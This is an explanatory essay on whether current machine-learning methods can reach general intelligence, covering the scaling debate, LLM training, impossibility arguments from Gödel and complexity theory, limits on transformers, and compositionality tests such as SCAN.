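# Obstacles to artificial general intelligence: what current methods may lack, how long the missing ideas would take, and what follows for safety work

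## What the dispute is about and how the argument runs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do, or learn to do, nearly any intellectual task as well as a capable person. Several of the largest technology companies are trying to build one, mainly by improving large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text. Researchers disagree about whether existing methods are enough. Some think current machine learning lacks something general intelligence requires, and that supplying it will take new ideas and possibly decades.

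Much of the dispute is about scaling, which means improving a system with more computing power, more data or a larger network while keeping the method largely the same. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said before leaving the company in 2025 that scaling LLMs will not produce human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose early work did much to show what scaling could do, thinks the field has returned to an "age of research". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* collected these views in 2026 and added that there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

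### How developers train a large language model

An LLM is a neural network made of many layers of simple units, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on the result. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and what the model has learned is stored in its weights. Kimi K3, a Chinese model of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the general term for adjustable numbers such as weights, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

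Training begins with pre-training, in which the network learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 2.30 if *p* was 0.1, 0.69 if *p* was 0.5, and zero only if *p* was 1. The algorithm works out how much each weight contributed to the penalty and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that repeating this over billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

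A network that has to predict the last line of a worked sum does better if it can do the sum. Much of the argument between sceptics and their critics is about whether networks learn to do the sum or find a looser statistical shortcut that works most of the time.

Developers then train the model further with supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. At first the scores came mostly from human preferences, but increasingly they come from automatic checks on tasks with a definite right answer, such as mathematics and code.

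*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents a clear case of a pre-trained text predictor being trained to reason without human examples of reasoning. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek used fixed rules to score each of the model's attempts. The rules checked the format and either compared the final answer with the correct one or ran the code the model had written. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes this method. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its working was hard to read and mixed languages. The team therefore built a second version, which began with a few thousand readable examples and then alternated between training on scored attempts and training on examples. R1-Zero is more interesting for the sceptical argument, because a good deal of step-by-step reasoning came from a text predictor after only practice scored by rules.

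An LLM's weights stay fixed after training, whatever a user types. The model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its context window, but the window has limited length and the learning disappears when the session closes. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The weights stay fixed partly for practical reasons. *Memento-Skills* (2026) cites the cost and complexity of updating them continually, and works around the problem by having the model write what it learns into an external store of skills that it can consult later. Developers also retrain their models and release new versions, so fixed weights reflect how companies run LLMs today and don't show that LLMs are unable to learn on the job.

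Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a place to keep notes, and a computer on which it can run programs. An AI agent is a model set up this way to pursue a goal over many steps.

### The argument in five steps

Sceptics differ over what is missing. Call it X, which might be causal reasoning, or the ability to combine known parts by rule, or lasting learning from experience. The argument then has the same shape each time:

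1. General intelligence needs X.
2. Current systems lack X.
3. More of the same will not produce X.
4. So general intelligence requires a new idea.
5. New ideas of that kind take a long time.

The argument concludes that AGI is far off. Refuting any one premise defeats it, but how much of the sceptic's case survives depends on which premise fails. If X turns out to be unnecessary, the whole case about X fails. If a new idea is necessary but researchers (or AI systems doing research) find such ideas quickly, the sceptic was right that current methods lack something but wrong about how long it would take to find. Defeating the argument does not show that AGI is near, since limits on money or electricity, or ordinary engineering problems, could still delay it.

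The fourth of the argument's five lines follows from the first three, so the argument can fail in four places. If each of the other four lines has an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has a probability of about 41%, which is lower than most people would guess from reading five plausible sentences. But the sceptic can fairly reply that only one such argument has to hold. If there are three candidates for X, each giving an independent argument with a 41% probability, the chance that at least one holds is about 79%. Real candidates overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Still, because one is enough, the candidates need separate treatment, and a success against one of them settles less than it seems to.

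The argument has most often gone wrong in moving from "current systems lack X" to "more of the same will not produce X". Today's failures are evidence about today's systems, and later ones may not share them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander revisited lists of mistakes that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had collected from early GPT models, and pointed out that later versions had soon stopped making most of them. Marcus granted that each version was more likely to get a given example right, but answered that the underlying problem remained. His position is coherent, since particular mistakes can be fixed without fixing their cause. But sceptics who hold it still need to explain how the underlying problem would show up in a system's behaviour, other than through mistakes that later versions stop making.

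The same thing can happen to a whole panel of experts. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts agreed AI could not solve mathematical problems that require novel insight. By November a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains about people who respond to each such event by naming a new test, which he calls a "neverending shell game". The complaint is fair against anyone who waits until a test is passed to name a different missing ability, but it has less force against someone who named the ability in advance and only now finds that the test for it was poor. Telling the two apart takes some care.

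### Why "current methods" is a moving boundary

The meaning of "more of the same" depends on what counts as current methods. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a 2019 list of sceptical arguments by the research group AI Impacts, defines them as techniques that people already know, with no "qualitatively new ideas". This definition is sensible, and it means that new ideas become part of current methods once people know them.

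The way large language models (LLMs) are trained has changed considerably. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it was a text predictor trained to follow instructions through reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's o1, in December 2024, was also trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. By the middle of 2026, companies were judging their flagship models chiefly on long tasks carried out with tools, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* records scores on one series of agent tests rising from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026. All of these models are LLMs, but a critic who wrote in 2020 that LLMs could not do some piece of reasoning was describing models trained differently.

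Defenders and sceptics of current methods can disagree about whether o1 and R1 involved a new idea. A defender can say that nothing new was necessary, because reinforcement learning is decades older than LLMs (Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described one of its central algorithms in the 1980s). A sceptic can say that pure text prediction did fall short, as predicted, and that applying reinforcement learning to chains of reasoning was the missing step. Both descriptions fit the facts. But on the sceptic's description, the missing step came about two years after ChatGPT, which counts against the premise that such ideas take long.

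Tools make the boundary even harder to draw. Symbolic AI is the older tradition of programs that work by explicit rules, and some sceptics think general intelligence needs a combination of neural networks and symbolic parts. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus) argues for this combination and against the view that scaling is enough. But a programming language is a symbolic system, so an LLM that writes a Python program, runs it and reads the result is arguably such a combination already. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* calls the definition of neuro-symbolic AI blurry and includes systems of this kind. The same question arises for the Riemann proof, which is written in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and is 17.4 million lines long by the count in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann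 Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Marcus calls Lean a special-purpose symbolic AI system and stresses how heavily the proof depended on it. On that description, a neural network and a symbolic system produced the proof together, but one could equally describe the work as an LLM using a tool.

The most useful way to resolve this is to date the claim. As of December 2026, current methods include pre-training on text, reinforcement learning from human preferences and automatic checks, and models that run code, search the web and use proof checkers. These methods seem fairly stable for now. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a developer's account of a model released in September, reports no new algorithm in the later stages of training and credits essentially all the gains there to larger, more varied and more easily checked practice tasks. This counts as scaling because the data grew while the method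 stayed the same, but it also took skilled work beyond buying more chips.

### The list of 2019

AI Impacts collected arguments for the sceptical case but did not set out to defend it. Its researchers Robert Long and Asya Bergal began with well-known criticisms, searched for more, and asked colleagues for suggestions. They kept arguments that sounded plausible to them or that other researchers took seriously, and chose not to rank them. They also cited works that support pessimism whether or not the writers were pessimists themselves, so being cited does not prove that a writer thought current methods would fail. They left out arguments that only weaken the optimists' case, such as the claim that the press had exaggerated recent progress.

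The list has two kinds of argument, "inside view" and "outside view", and a person can accept either kind without the other. Inside view arguments are claims that current methods have a limit because of how they work. They support the premises that systems lack X and that more of the same will not supply it. Outside view arguments leave aside how the methods work and draw on how comparable undertakings have gone, such as how long other sciences took to solve their hardest problems. They mostly support the premise that the remaining ideas will be slow to arrive.

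| Items on the list | What they claim | Section that tests them |
|---|---|---|
| Compositionality, symbolic rules, hierarchical structure | Networks pick up statistical patterns and do not learn abstract rules or handle nested structure such as grammar | Rules and the recombination of known parts |
| Causal models, common sense | Networks do not build flexible models of what causes what, or apply everyday knowledge to new situations | Causes, physical experience and world models |
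| Data hunger, innate knowledge, transfer | Learning needs too much data, or prior knowledge nobody can build in, and lessons do not carry over to other tasks | Learning from few examples and learning after training |
| Lack of progress | Tasks set decades ago, such as skilled handling by a robot arm, remain unsolved | Causes, physical experience and world models |
| Other fields | Some sciences took centuries, and AI may be one of them | From a number of missing ideas to a number of years |
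| Past predictions | Earlier researchers wrongly expected their own methods to suffice | What experts estimate and how earlier predictions fared |

Some parts of the AI Impacts list have held up better than others over the past seven years. Chatbots now routinely do open-ended question answering, the other long-unsolved task that AI Impacts gave as an example. The list also has no separate entries for two of the objections heard most often today, that models do not go on learning after training and that they cannot produce new ideas.

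AI Impacts also excluded all arguments that a machine might perform like a person and still lack something inside, such as consciousness or real understanding. Its reason, taken from the philosopher David Chalmers, is that a system with human-level outputs would transform the world whatever it was like inside. That seems right for questions about timing and safety. It also means that a sceptic can count the lack of X as an obstacle only if X affects what a system can do.

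### Whether AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, four professors at the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that by reasonable standards current LLMs already are AGI (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). According to Erika Johnson's account of the essay for the university, they define general intelligence as breadth (ability across mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work) together with depth (strong performance within each). Their definition does not require perfection or mastery of every task, because no human has these. It also does not require a human-like design or superhuman abilities.

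They then grade the evidence in three tiers, much as one might judge a person. The lowest tier is ordinary literacy and conversation, for which they can cite a 2025 experiment where judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The second is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. They argue that LLMs have met the lower two tiers and that this is enough, since we credit people with general intelligence even if they have never revolutionised a science. To the objection that models invent facts, they reply that humans have false memories. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

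Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal and published a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version, accuses the essay of changing the meaning of AGI. The three say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many environments. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, isolate narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers also train on material that closely resembles the tests. A model can therefore score well but perform poorly when the setting changes slightly, as the three report from studies of medical models.

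This is a strong objection, and anyone can test it by changing the setting. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite 2023 studies of how much of a typical job AI could do, which predate the systems in dispute. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but this is a forecast and depends on how fast firms adopt the technology as well as on what it can do.

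They also argue that similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether they contain people, even photographs they have never seen, and nobody concludes that pigeons reason abstractly. In one experiment they describe, LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts, but where the evidence was mixed, the people tended to hold back and the models gave confident answers anyway. This is a good example, but it supports the case about behaviour better than the case about mechanisms, because misplaced confidence is itself behaviour that a better test would catch. A difference in process that never affects performance falls under the arguments that AI Impacts set aside. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature*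 essay to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does. A reader who rejects functionalism will not accept any amount of performance as proof.

The two camps are partly arguing about different premises because they define general intelligence differently. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, current systems lack nothing that general intelligence needs, so the sceptical argument has no starting point. When a critic names something the systems do lack, such as a body, Chen and colleagues deny that general intelligence needs it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues include reliability in new situations in their definition, so what remains is to test by experiment whether current systems lack it. Even if they are right that AGI is not here yet, that would leave open whether further scaling of current methods will produce it.

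The dispute also changes with how strictly AGI is defined. AI Impacts defined human-level AI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task, including plumbing, better and more cheaply than human workers. By that standard LeCun is plainly right about the gap. When Elon Musk greeted the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, uses a much looser definition. He has said that AGI already exists, meaning an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, R&D World reports. *Definitional alignment before capability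 alignment* (2026) argues that the general problem with defining AGI by performance is that whoever makes the claim also picks the tasks. It concedes that demanding further proof of generality can start to look like metaphysics if a system already does expert work across a wide range of paid jobs.

The Riemann proof shows how much depends on the definition of AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but denied that it was AGI, because the mathematician Levent Alpöge had guided the work for months and because Lean and its library of formal mathematics have no counterpart in medicine or business. These objections hardly matter if AGI is defined by peak achievement, but they matter a good deal if it requires competence across nearly all intellectual tasks, since most of those tasks have no proof checker.

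AGI here means a system that can do, or learn to do, nearly any intellectual task as well as a capable person. This definition does not require manual skill, though physical experience might still prove necessary for understanding the world. Because the definition includes learning, it is hard to deny that AGI needs some form of lasting learning, which makes fixed weights a serious candidate for an obstacle. For most of the proposed gaps, the dispute is over whether the systems of 2026 still have them and whether extending current methods will close them.

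A few critics draw a much stronger conclusion. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. If that is true, no new idea would help, and there would be no point in estimating how long one would take.

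## Attempted proofs that machines or learning cannot reach general intelligence

People who call AGI impossible may mean that no computer program could match a human mind, however it was made. A proof of this would end the project. Others may accept that such a program is possible but think it is out of reach, because finding it by learning from data would take more time than anyone will ever have. Still others may mean only that particular tasks are beyond the transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs. A proof of that would only lead engineers to look for another design.

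### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The best-known argument that no program could match a mind uses a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a machine can check, and it is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. For any consistent formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, F would be inconsistent. Since F is consistent, it does not prove G, which is what G states, so G is true.

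The philosopher John Lucas turned this against machines in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine produces everything a human mathematician can prove. Its output then matches that of a formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, F cannot prove its own sentence G.
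3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something F cannot, which contradicts the supposition. Since F could have been any system, no machine matches the mathematician.

The usual objection, which Hilary Putnam raised in 1960, is to the third step. Gödel's reasoning establishes that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture all of the mathematician's own reasoning, and nobody has written such a system down, let alone checked that it is consistent. Mathematicians can also be wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him of a contradiction in it.

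Penrose replied that mathematicians find and correct their mistakes, so the argument should concern what they can establish beyond doubt after correction. David Chalmers answered in 1995 that the problem is the assumption that we can know our own reasoning is sound. That assumption alone leads to a contradiction, so the contradiction gives no reason to reject the idea that we are machines.

Even a repaired version would be a weaker objection to AGI than it seems. Alan Turing pointed out in 1947 that theorems of this kind limit machines that never make mistakes, and don't limit how intelligent a fallible machine might be. LLMs guess and make mistakes, as people do. AGI also only has to match capable people, none of whom has ever written out the sentence G for a system describing a whole brain. Penrose's broader view, that mathematical insight is beyond computation, is easier to test, and the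 proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help is strong evidence against it.

### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach the same conclusion from physics and biology. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and body in their surroundings. The parts of such a system change how they behave as they interact, energy keeps flowing through it, and its behaviour depends on a context that never quite repeats. It is also non-ergodic, meaning roughly that a record of its past, however long, may not be representative of its future. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mathematics can describe such systems only in part, never well enough to reproduce their behaviour, and that computers can run only mathematical models. They conclude that no computer will have human-level intelligence.

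The argument's weak point is the inference that a program can't match what a system does if it can't model the system. No program can predict next month's storms, because weather is chaotic, but programs routinely produce realistic storms. An AGI would have to do a person's work, not predict what that particular person will do next, and there may be many ways to do the work without copying a brain, just as aircraft fly without copying birds. Training a neural network is one way to get a useful program when nobody can write down the equations.

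*There Is No General AI: Why Turing Machines Cannot Pass the Turing Test*, a 2019 paper by Landgrebe and Smith, also made a testable prediction, but GPT-4.5 passed such a test in the 2025 experiment that Chen and colleagues cite. Those conversations lasted about five minutes, so a defender can fairly object that they were short, but the argument doesn't specify how long a conversation must last before the machine fails. Landgrebe and Smith's point about non-ergodic systems does give a reason to expect trouble when circumstances change after training. That would support the claim that machines need lasting learning, which is much weaker than the claim that general AI is impossible.

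### A proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant what Lucas and Penrose deny. They assume that thinking is a form of computation, so that a program which behaves like a person exists. They then claim to prove that nobody can find it by learning in a feasible amount of time.

They imagine an engineer with perfect data and free use of every learning method, present or future. A situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, and a behaviour *b* is a string of fixed length from a set *B* of possible behaviours. For each situation, some subset *B*ₛ contains the behaviours a human might show. The engineer can draw as many examples (*s*, *b*) as the available time allows from a distribution *D*, and has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

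Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing. The extra term ε(*n*) may be tiny, but it must be non-negligible, meaning that it does not shrink faster than every fraction of the form 1/*n*ᵈ. If people would show only one of four possible behaviours, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and a program that succeeds 26% of the time would pass. The learning method only has to find such a program with a probability that is also non-negligible. These requirements are deliberately very weak, because a task that is infeasible under them should be at least as hard in real life.

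The proof works by reduction, showing that a fast method for one problem would yield a fast method for another that is already known to be hard. "Fast" means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The input to the hard problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, is a set of samples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. The samples are guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either some short, efficient program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which case holds.

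If a fast learning method existed, we could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. We would run it on the samples many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best score. If a perfect program exists, at least one run will almost certainly produce a program that beats chance. If none exists, nothing the method finds can beat chance. The best score therefore shows whether a perfect program exists. Since solving Perfect-vs-Chance quickly is supposed to be infeasible, no such learning method can exist.

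The theorem assumes that some problems in NP have no fast solution. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. The procedure above uses random samples, so the assumption must also exclude fast randomised methods. Specialists write this as NP ⊄ BPP, and it implies the more famous P ≠ NP. Most of them believe both. But P ≠ NP was still unproved on 25 November, when Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that for the first time he felt a proof was not far off.

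### Why the proof would rule out too much

The assumption about NP is reasonable. The main objection, which Guerzhoy (2024) raises in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that *D* changes its meaning during the proof. In the explanation, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it is the distribution given in the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which can be any that a computer can sample in polynomial time. These include distributions that scramble the answer with a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to be infeasible to reverse. A learning method could succeed on human behaviour but fail on those distributions, in which case the reduction would not work.

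The proof shows that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution. Computer scientists have known for decades that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn. But human behaviour is one particular distribution with a lot of structure. For instance, a record of human chess moves mostly obeys the rules of chess.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out learning tasks that are known to be learnable. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, yet neural networks have learned to label those photographs. The same kind of substitution would make it infeasible to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is trivial. In pre-training, where the situation is a stretch of human writing and the behaviour is the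 next token, an LLM does far better than blind guessing, although the theorem was meant to rule out doing even slightly better.

van Rooij and colleagues expected people to object that existing systems seem to work. They answer that the success is an illusion of weak testing, that small problems may be solvable, and that errors become overwhelming as situations become more complex. More rigorous tests do often expose differences between models and people. But a difference from people is a long way from performance near chance, which is what the theorem would require.

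Guerzhoy thinks the proof could conceivably be repaired, but the repair would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to allow for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others, since a method with the right bias can learn what a blind search would miss. Looking for a subset of human behaviour that is hard to learn, because people can carry out any algorithm, might not work either. People do long calculations with pen and paper, and the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the working.

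The paper makes a stronger case against the claim that AGI is inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls success inevitable needs a method guaranteed to find the program, and nobody has one. That is fair, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is learnable. But engineers often have good reason to expect success without a guarantee.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

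Results about transformers are narrower and much more secure. A transformer attaches a list of numbers to each token in its input, and each layer updates all the lists at once by combining information from different tokens. After the last layer, the model outputs one new token. The number of layers is fixed (GPT-3 had 96), so the model performs the same number of consecutive operations before each new token, however long the problem is.

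William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that circuits in a class called TC⁰ can reproduce anything a transformer does in one pass, provided that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and their gates can take majority votes. They can add, multiply, count and sort, but they seem to be bad at long chains of steps in which each step depends on the one before.

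Keeping track of swaps is a good example. Put five books on a shelf in the order A B C D E and make four swaps:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| Positions 2 and 4 | C D B E A |

The order of the swaps matters, because making the second before the first would leave the shelf at E A C D B after two moves instead of the table's B E C D A. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most specialists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can give the final order in one pass for sequences of every length. With four books, shallow circuits are enough.

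This limit still allows long sequences of swaps, because a network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 rounds for a million. If each round took two layers, 96 layers could in theory handle 2⁴⁸ swaps, or about 280 trillion. Training may well fail to find this method, but the failure would then come from training rather than from the number of layers.

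A transformer can overcome this limit by writing out its steps. Each row of the table depends only on the previous row and the next swap, so the model can easily produce it in one pass, then read it back as input for the next row. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the benefit depends on how many steps the model writes. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length, they add little. If it grows linearly, they are enough for tasks like tracking swaps. With a polynomial number of steps, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

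So the limit applies to a model that must answer at once, and it stopped describing the best systems when developers began training models to reason at length. The remaining question is reliability. The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but they do not guarantee that training will find them. A model that gets each row right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,000 rows without an error only about 37% of the time. A model with tools can avoid these errors by writing a short program to make the swaps.

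### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would mean that some problems take more than polynomial time, but it wouldn't establish how much more. To estimate that, researchers relied on a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions with at most three variables each. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Its strong form, SETH, concerns conditions with more variables, and implies that as the number of variables per condition grows, even the best possible method does little better than trying every setting.

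AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the new running time as roughly 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), up to a constant in the exponent. The improvement grows extremely slowly with *n*. With that constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 97% of *n* for a million variables and falls to half of *n* only when *n* reaches 2²⁵⁶.

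Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers had assumed ETH, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Several papers used SETH to argue for limits on the speed of transformers. Attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. The papers argued that no method could do the same job much faster. These limits on speed did not imply that there was any intellectual task a transformer could not perform.

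| Lower bound | Assumption behind it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention needs close to quadratic time | SETH | Lost its support, may still be true |
| Finding two perpendicular vectors in a large collection needs close to quadratic time | SETH | Lost its support, may still be true |
| Finding the largest fully connected group in a network of *n* points needs exponential time | ETH | Lost its support, may still be true |
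| No fast method learns every distribution that a computer can sample quickly | NP ⊄ BPP | Assumption stands, unproved |
| One pass of a fixed-depth transformer cannot track five objects through swaps of every length | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Unaffected by the failure of ETH |

This only slightly weakens van Rooij and colleagues' argument, because their theorem needs only the assumption about NP. Their description of the resources as "astronomical" needs a stronger assumption. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), William Gasarch suggests a weaker replacement for ETH that would be enough for their purpose, namely that 3-SAT needs more than 2 to the power of *n*ᶜ steps for some *c* between 0 and 1.

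Gasarch's post also contains a note he wrote about two years earlier on why he believed four conjectures about hard problems, one of them P ≠ NP. For the other three, including ETH, he had only his own opinion and the failure of many people to find faster methods. AI systems have since found faster methods in all three cases. Sceptics about AGI often reason in the same way, inferring from many failed attempts that no method exists, and this record should make them more cautious. For P ≠ NP, Gasarch had the further reason that a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for every problem in NP. The October result is far from being such a method.

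In November OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, though Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that this does not settle P versus NP itself. A proof of P ≠ NP would strengthen the case that Perfect-vs-Chance is infeasible, but it would not answer Guerzhoy's objection, because someone would still have to show that human behaviour is among the distributions that are hard to learn.

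## Rules and the recombination of known parts

There is no proof that learning must fail, so sceptics have to name an ability that neural networks lack and show by experiment that they lack it. One of the oldest candidates is compositionality, the ability to understand and produce new combinations of known parts by rule. For example, anyone who knows what "twice" means can apply it to a verb they learned a minute ago.

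### The argument from systematicity

Nobody understands the sentence "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), built an argument against neural networks on this observation. Someone who had memorised a phrase book could know one of the sentences and not the other, but real speakers are never like that. Their ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others, which Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity. Their target was connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units that does not operate on symbols. The argument runs roughly as follows:

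1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, as the two sentences do.
3. Connectionist networks do not build thoughts out of parts that they can rearrange.
4. So the mind is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs, much as transistors run a program.

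Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that the argument, if it worked, would show that no network of any kind could be systematic. But a network can implement an ordinary computer, and the brain is much like a network. He traced the mistake to Fodor and Pylyshyn's picture of a network in which each concept has a single unit. In such a network, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" switch on the same units, so the difference between them is lost. Most connectionists preferred to spread each concept over many units. The pattern for John can then differ according to whether he loves or is loved, and Chalmers pointed to three existing models that worked this way.

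Critics have also attacked the second premise. *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism* argues that the inference from systematicity to a symbolic mind is invalid. *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma that remains: either networks fail to explain systematic thought, or they explain it by implementing a symbolic system and so offer no alternative to one. The second outcome would disappoint a psychologist who wanted a new theory of the mind, but not an engineer, because a network that had learned to implement a symbolic system would still be a product of training. For AGI, then, the question is whether training produces systematic behaviour, which researchers can test.

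### Teaching a network to jump twice

Lake and Baroni ran the best-known test in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). They created a tiny language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each of which translates into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping once and walking three times. They trained small recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on others.

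| What the networks had to do after training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Follow a random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Follow commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combine "turn left" with other words, after seeing the command only on its own | 90.3% |
| Combine "jump" with other words, after seeing the command only on its own | 1.2% |

The networks were trained on "run", "run twice" and "jump", but could not interpret "jump twice". They did far better with "turn left" because the turning action also occurs in other training commands, such as "walk left", which showed how it combines. Even then, one network interpreted "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who understood the words making this mistake.

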